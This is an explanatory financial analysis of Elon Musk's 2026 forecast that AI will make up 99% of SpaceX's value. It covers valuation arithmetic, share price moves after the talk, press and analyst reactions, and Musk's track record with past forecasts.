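Counting parts of SpaceX's other businesses as AI would raise AI's share, but even a generous count could fall short of 99%. Suppose AI is worth $10 trillion and the rest of the company $1.5 trillion, so that AI's share is 87%. Counting half of the rest as AI raises the share only to 93%. Reaching 99% would require counting about 92% of the rest as AI, including nearly all of Starlink.

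Counting the rockets as AI, on the grounds that they may one day launch mostly AI satellites, would matter much less. Morgan Stanley gives the Space segment only $8 of its $300 target. Moving that $8 to AI would raise AI's share from 58% to 61%, and Starlink would still be the obstacle to reaching 99%.

SpaceX can also change its segments, because US accounting rules base them on how a company's management reviews the business. It would normally have to restate earlier results to match, so investors could see how much of any increase in AI's share came from the change. Someone judging Musk's forecast could keep using the August 2026 segments.

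AI's share would also rise if the rest of SpaceX lost value. With AI worth $2.2 trillion, the rest would have to fall to about $22 billion for AI to reach 99%, which is 96% below even Morningstar's June estimate. A rival network or a serious failure of Starlink's satellites could greatly reduce the value of the rest, but it would probably hurt AI too, because Starlink's profits help pay for the data centres and the planned AI satellites would send their results through its network.

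Selling Starlink or turning it into a separate company would lower N without any such disaster, leaving only the launch business alongside AI. If the launch business were worth $27 billion, Granda's median estimate after adjusting for growth, AI would need to be worth $2.6 trillion to make up 99%. If it were worth Morgan Stanley's $8 a share, AI would need to be worth nearly $11 trillion. The forecast could then technically come true, but mainly because SpaceX had given up its most profitable business.

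A merger with Tesla, which Musk was reportedly considering in October, would probably have the opposite effect, because it would add a large car business to N. Musk could argue that self-driving cars and humanoid robots count as AI. The effect would then depend on how much of Tesla's value an analyst attributed to cars that people drive.

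## How the remarks were received, and Musk's record with such forecasts

SpaceX's shares rose almost 10% on 12 August, the first full trading day after the company published the talk, but the 99% forecast probably contributed little to the rise. The shares had been climbing steeply since the week before, and most of what Musk said about AI repeated his earnings call of 4 August. Few analysts or reporters examined the 99% figure. Those who covered the talk wrote more about the September claim, which they could check sooner.

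### The share price

Prices marked "about" in the table are worked out from the percentage changes that news outlets reported.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Change from previous row | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | $125.33 | – | SpaceX published its results after the close |
| 5 August | $108.27 | −14% | Investors reacted to the results |
| 6 August | about $115 | +6% | Many insiders could sell for the first time |
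| 7 August | about $133 | +16% | Argus Research upgraded the shares |
| 11 August | about $133 | 0% | SpaceX published the talk |
| 12 August | $146.15 | +10% | First full trading day after the talk |
| 13 October | $163.42 | +12% | Morgan Stanley kept its $300 target |
| 20 October | about $148 | −10% | SpaceX published its third-quarter results after the close |

SpaceX's shares fell on 5 August because of its spending. They closed down 13.61%, even though revenue beat forecasts and the loss was smaller than analysts expected, as The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Aug. 5* (2026) recorded. David Trainer, head of the research firm New Constructs, said the market was starting to doubt that such heavy AI spending would pay off for all the companies doing it, according to CBS News' *Why SpaceX stock is falling despite strong revenue growth* (2026). Condon (2026), in *SpaceX races toward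 Musk’s $1 trillion dream*, wrote that investors also worried Musk had oversold them on space travel and Grok.

The shares fell as low as $104.83 that month, less than half their June peak of $225.64. A week after the results, they were back above their initial offering price of $135. On 12 August they reached $149.60 during trading, up 12.2%, and closed at their highest level since 10 July, according to 金融界's *SpaceX收市飙升近10% 马斯克谈论星链爆炸式增长* (2026). The day's gain added about $170 billion to SpaceX's market value.

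### Why the talk does not explain the rise

Most of the recovery came before the talk, when the shares gained about 23% on 6 and 7 August. Before then, people could trade less than 5% of SpaceX's shares, according to Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026). The rest belonged to founders, employees and early investors who had agreed not to sell for a time, an arrangement called a lockup. The first major release from the lockup, on 6 August, freed about 912 million shares, which more than doubled the number available.

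Traders had expected the price to drop. Gil Luria of the broker D.A. Davidson said the shares had fallen almost daily for three or four weeks because funds were selling ahead of the release and planning to buy back afterwards (Roytburg, 2026, *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally*). But few insiders sold. A former employee told Roytburg that staff were not desperate for cash because they had been able to sell some shares in company buybacks about twice a year for a decade.

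Short sellers rushing to buy shares may have pushed the price up further. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, and loses money if the price rises. Semafor's Liz Hoffman had warned of such a squeeze on the day of the results. Short sellers still had many shares to buy back when the price jumped on 12 August, and they lost roughly $3 billion on paper that day. Their positions had fallen from more than 36% of tradable shares to about 16% within days, according to figures from the data firm S3 Partners cited in The Star's *SpaceX nears IPO price again after staging US$327bil rally* (2026), but this was because the number of tradable shares had grown from 639 million to 1.55 billion. In absolute terms, their positions went from about 230 million shares to about 250 million, so short sellers as a group had not yet cut back.

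SpaceX had also announced a chip factory in Texas, which investors seemed to like, and analysts were still raising their estimates after the results. In the talk itself, Musk disclosed that Starlink had 22 million mobile users, far more than investors had expected. 金融界 led its report on the rise with that disclosure and did not mention the 99% forecast.

The market's reaction to the earnings call is the best reason to doubt that the AI forecasts moved the price. On 4 August Musk had already given investors the compute target, the revenue per watt and the forecast of $1 trillion in revenue in 2030, and the shares fell 14%. He added the September date and the 99% figure on 11 August, but investors who distrusted the earlier forecasts had little reason to believe the new ones.

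Even if the 99% forecast had caused the whole $170 billion rise, investors would not have believed it much. A SpaceX certain to reach $50 trillion by August 2031 would be worth about $32 trillion today, so investors could have produced that gain by raising the chance they gave that outcome by about half a percentage point.

Insiders became free to sell more of their shares through the autumn, which makes later prices hard to interpret as well. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026), most insiders could sell about 7% of their holdings on each of five dates from late August to late October, another 28% after the third-quarter results, and the remainder around 8 December. The first release, of up to 20%, had come five days before SpaceX published the talk, so many of the employees who heard Musk predict an "astronomical" value had just had to decide whether to sell.

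### What analysts did

Analysts raised their forecasts after the August results, and Musk's remarks seem to have had little effect on them. Patra and Kapadia reported that by 14 August the average estimate of AI revenue had risen by 25% for 2026 but by only 4.5% for the third quarter. Most of the increase must therefore have been for the fourth quarter, the period in which Musk said AI would "significantly exceed" the rest. Patra and Kapadia attributed the revisions to the results. Analysts also raised their estimate of third-quarter AI capital spending by 55%, so they expected the extra revenue to be expensive.

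Nearly 80% of the analysts covering SpaceX already rated it a "buy" before the talk, with an average target price of about $221. Argus had just joined them, citing "rapid payback" on the data centres. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley thought the condition of the business did not justify the level of pessimism about the shares, according to SiliconANGLE. But CFRA kept its recommendation to sell, as DeFotis noted, and Matt Maley of the broker Miller Tabak said investors would have to decide whether to pay "such an expensive price" for a company that would take many years to fulfil its promise.

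Price targets don't show whether analysts agree with the 99% forecast. A target is usually an estimate for the next 12 months, and most analysts publish only a total for the company, so an analyst who expects AI to be half of SpaceX's value in 2031 could set the same target as one who expects 99%. Analysts who do value the segments separately put AI's share far below Musk's figure.

### What the press made of it

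Chinese financial media gave the 99% forecast the most prominence. It was in the headlines of Long's near-complete text for Wallstreetcn and 胡 (2026), *五年后AI将占到SpaceX价值的99%”，马斯克再强调AI叙事*, for the business news outlet Yicai. 胡 treated the figure as a sign of how Musk wanted people to see SpaceX, and pointed out that the company's plans for computing in orbit still rely on reusable rockets and mass-produced satellites. That is a good objection to any valuation that gives rockets almost no value. Two days earlier, Yicai had run a column by the economist Tao Dong under a headline saying that SpaceX's investors were buying faith in Musk rather than mobile telecoms.

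In the American press, Terzo (2026) quoted the forecast in full in *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value of SpaceX'* and took it fairly seriously. She thought it carried more weight because Musk expected AI revenue to exceed SpaceX's other revenue almost immediately. That should add only a little weight, because AI could supply 52% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, and still be far from 99% of the company's value. She saw Nvidia as the clearest winner for ordinary investors, which makes sense because Nvidia gets paid for the chips whether or not SpaceX earns a return on them.

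Terzo also quotes Musk as saying that AI would exceed "all other space revenue", where other accounts have "all other SpaceX revenue". AI revenue had already passed the Space segment's in the first quarter, so on Terzo's wording the forecast would have come true months before Musk made it. Fortune and The Motley Fool made a different mistake, reporting the 99% as a share of revenue rather than value.

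The sceptical technology press concentrated on Musk's claim about September. The Next Web called big promises "the house style" and recalled Grokipedia, Musk's online encyclopedia, which was supposed to beat Wikipedia but stopped updating. It gave the September claim more credit than the others because it had a date. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Could Overtake Starlink* (2026) was more careful about the evidence, calling the claim "unproven" and noting that SpaceX doesn't publish monthly revenue for its segments. It also listed the Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI contracts, which were the best reason in August to believe Musk. On 2 September, Lango's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Overtake Rockets at SpaceX… This Month* (2026) still presented the claim to investors as an open question. Other reporters were more interested in Musk's plan to train Grok on staff data.

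Specialist space reporters contributed more on the hardware than on the forecast. In November, Jewett reported on the Starship catch and Smith on the FCC licence. The orbital plan needs both, and these reports are more informative about its prospects than most of the August coverage.

Some of the harshest judgements came before the talk. On 24 June Fortune published an interview with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, under a headline quoting him as saying that SpaceX "isn't an AI company" and calling xAI "a complete train wreck". Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, and once sat on its board. When he spoke, investors had seen accounts only up to March, which put AI at 17% of revenue. That figure was out of date by October, but part of his criticism still applied, because SpaceX earned most of its AI revenue from renting chips to companies whose models were better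 than Grok. A day after Hoffman's remarks, Fortune reported that SoftBank's chief executive, whose company has invested heavily in data centres on Earth, had dismissed Musk's orbital ones and preferred to build on the ground as fast as possible.

### After the October results

The third-quarter results settled the argument about September for most people. Shares rose 7.77% to $159.28 in late trading on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 7.77% After Earnings, Exceed TipRanks Range* (2026). The gain seems to have lasted into the next day. Lincoln (2026), in *Needham & Company LLC Reaffirms Buy Rating for SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX)*, put the broker Needham's $250 target at 53% above the share price, which implies a price of about $163.

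The reaction differed from August's. SpaceX again spent heavily on AI and forecast that capital spending would about double in the fourth quarter, but this time the AI segment had made a profit. Starlink added 1.6 million subscribers, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected, Gerut reported. Investors who had bought the shares in June for Starlink were evidently willing to overlook the shortfall.

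The bank TD Cowen raised its price target for SpaceX from $200 to $224 (Edgeman, 2026, *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Price Target Raised to $224.00*). The 12% increase is modest for a company whose AI revenue had just tripled in three months, which suggests that TD Cowen had expected most of that growth. Morningstar also raised its valuation but still called the shares overvalued. By then, the sceptics accepted that AI revenue was large but doubted that it would last, because it came from a few tenants and, as Craig Moffett argued, ultimately depends on customers outside the technology industry.

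*SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026) lists a Starship launch and a possible merger with Tesla as the next events for financial advisers to watch. A merger would make the 99% forecast much harder to judge.

### Has Musk repeated the 99% forecast?

Musk does not appear to have repeated the 99% figure in public between August and early December 2026, and neither he nor SpaceX appears to have withdrawn it. On the October call, he raised his related forecasts for both compute and revenue. SpaceX also renamed its AI segment Super Intelligence, which suggests that its interest in AI had not faded.

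SpaceX made a more limited claim in the papers for its June share listing, which carry legal liability. It said that most of its value would come from AI, The Next Web reported, and a share of 51% would fit that description. Putting the 99% figure in a filing would be a much stronger commitment than a remark to staff, and investors would want to see the assumptions behind it.

### Musk's earlier forecasts

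Musk has made forecasts like this for more than a decade, at Tesla as well as SpaceX. The table lists those most relevant to the August talk.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | SpaceX would land and reuse both stages of its Falcon 9 rocket | A booster landed in December 2015 and another flew a second time in March 2017; SpaceX gave up on reusing the upper stage |
| February 2014 | Tesla would build 500,000 cars a year by 2020 | Tesla delivered just under 500,000 in 2020 |
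| January 2015 | SpaceX would offer satellite internet in about five years | Starlink opened a public trial in October 2020 |
| February 2015 | Tesla could be worth $700 billion by 2025, as much as Apple was then | Tesla passed $700 billion in January 2021 |
| July 2017 | Tesla could make 20,000 Model 3 cars in December | Tesla made about 2,400 in the whole fourth quarter, and reached the target rate around the middle of 2018 |
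| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| September 2019 | Starship would reach orbit in under six months | Starship reached orbit in 2026 |
| June 2022 | Without self-driving, Tesla would be "worth basically zero" | No clear test |
| September 2025 | About 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus, its humanoid robot | No deadline; in January 2026 Musk said Optimus was still in research and development |

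Musk's 2022 and 2025 forecasts about Tesla most resemble the 99% claim, because they also concern where a company's value will come from. The two conflict with each other. In June 2022 he said that nearly all of Tesla's value depended on self-driving cars, and a little over three years later he said that about four fifths of it would come from a robot. Both times he attributed most of the value to a product that Tesla had yet to sell in any quantity, while sales of its existing cars funded the development.

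Neither forecast has a clear result. Tesla was still worth more than $300 billion at its low point in January 2023, when its cars could not drive themselves without supervision. That seems far from zero, but Musk could reply that investors were paying for self-driving in advance. The Optimus forecast has the same problem, and it has no deadline. The 99% forecast is easier to test than either because it has a date and a precise number. It also starts from a stronger position, since AI already supplied a third of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter before the talk, whereas Optimus had brought in no meaningful revenue when Musk predicted it would make up 80% of Tesla's value.

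The 2015 forecast about Apple is the best precedent in Musk's favour. He arrived at a value of $700 billion for Tesla by assuming that its revenue would grow 50% a year for ten years from about $6 billion, that it would keep 10% of revenue as profit, and that investors would pay 20 times that profit. Tesla reached $700 billion four years early because investors paid far more for each dollar of profit than he had assumed. His assumptions imply revenue of nearly $350 billion in 2025, but Tesla took in about $95 billion.

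Something similar could happen at SpaceX, where investors might value AI at many trillions of dollars before it earns much. That alone would not make the 99% forecast come true, because the forecast is about AI's share of SpaceX's total value, and investors who get excited about a Musk company tend to pay more for all of it, including Starlink.

Musk's confidence is a poor guide to whether his forecasts will come true. In 2019 he said "next year for sure" about the million robotaxis, and in August 2026 he said "five years for sure" about AI reaching 99% of SpaceX's value. At the robotaxi event he conceded that he was sometimes late but said that he got things done. He did so with reusable boosters, which changed the launch industry. Competitors doubted for years that reuse would pay, but Falcon rockets flew 165 times in 2025.

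Starlink arrived almost exactly when Musk had said it would, but it has earned far less than SpaceX projected. Internal projections, which The Wall Street Journal obtained and published in January 2017, put the internet business's 2025 revenue at more than $30 billion, from over 40 million subscribers. SpaceX's entire Connectivity segment took in $11.4 billion that year, less than 40% of what the company had planned ten years earlier, and Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. Revenue fell short even though SpaceX built the new technology on schedule and dominated the market for it, so this case is probably a better guide to the revenue forecasts for 2028 or 2030 than the robotaxis are.

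The closest thing to a systematic count of Musk's missed forecasts is an analysis The Wall Street Journal published in August 2016. It found that Tesla had missed more than 20 of his projections in five years, and that it had reached ten of those goals late, by nearly a year on average. A systematic count would be more reliable than a list of famous examples, which tends to favour spectacular failures and successes. But this one is old, covers only Tesla, and does not give the total number of forecasts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

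### Signed contracts and unbuilt technology

Musk was almost certainly right about the September claim, which concerned revenue from contracts SpaceX had signed for data centres that were already running or nearly finished. The $100 billion annualised target for December is mostly based on the same kind of revenue. Few of his other well-known forecasts have depended so heavily on contracts already signed, so his record on such forecasts is good but short.

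Customers' orders alone don't ensure that Musk meets a forecast, as the Model 3 showed. In July 2017, Tesla had deposits from several hundred thousand people, and Musk was forecasting only five months ahead. His forecast was still more than eight times too high for the quarter's output because the factory didn't work as planned. Tesla then fixed the factory and reached the forecast rate about half a year late. The goal of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 is similar, because SpaceX knows how to build data centres and has customers for them, but must build several times faster than it ever has. Based on Musk's record with products that already work, a delay of six months to a year would be normal, though he might be on time, as he was with Tesla's half a million cars.

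Musk's record is much worse for technology that did not yet work when he gave the date. Robotaxis arrived four and a half years after his deadline of the end of 2020, and in tiny numbers. Starship took about seven years to do what he had hoped to do in six months. Reusable boosters and Starlink show that he can deliver things experts thought impractical, so Starmind can't be ruled out. But orbital computing could contribute much to SpaceX's value by August 2031 only if the satellites, the Terafab chip factory and thousands of Starship flights a year all arrived close to schedule. If any one of them slipped as far as the robotaxis did, orbital computing would miss that date.
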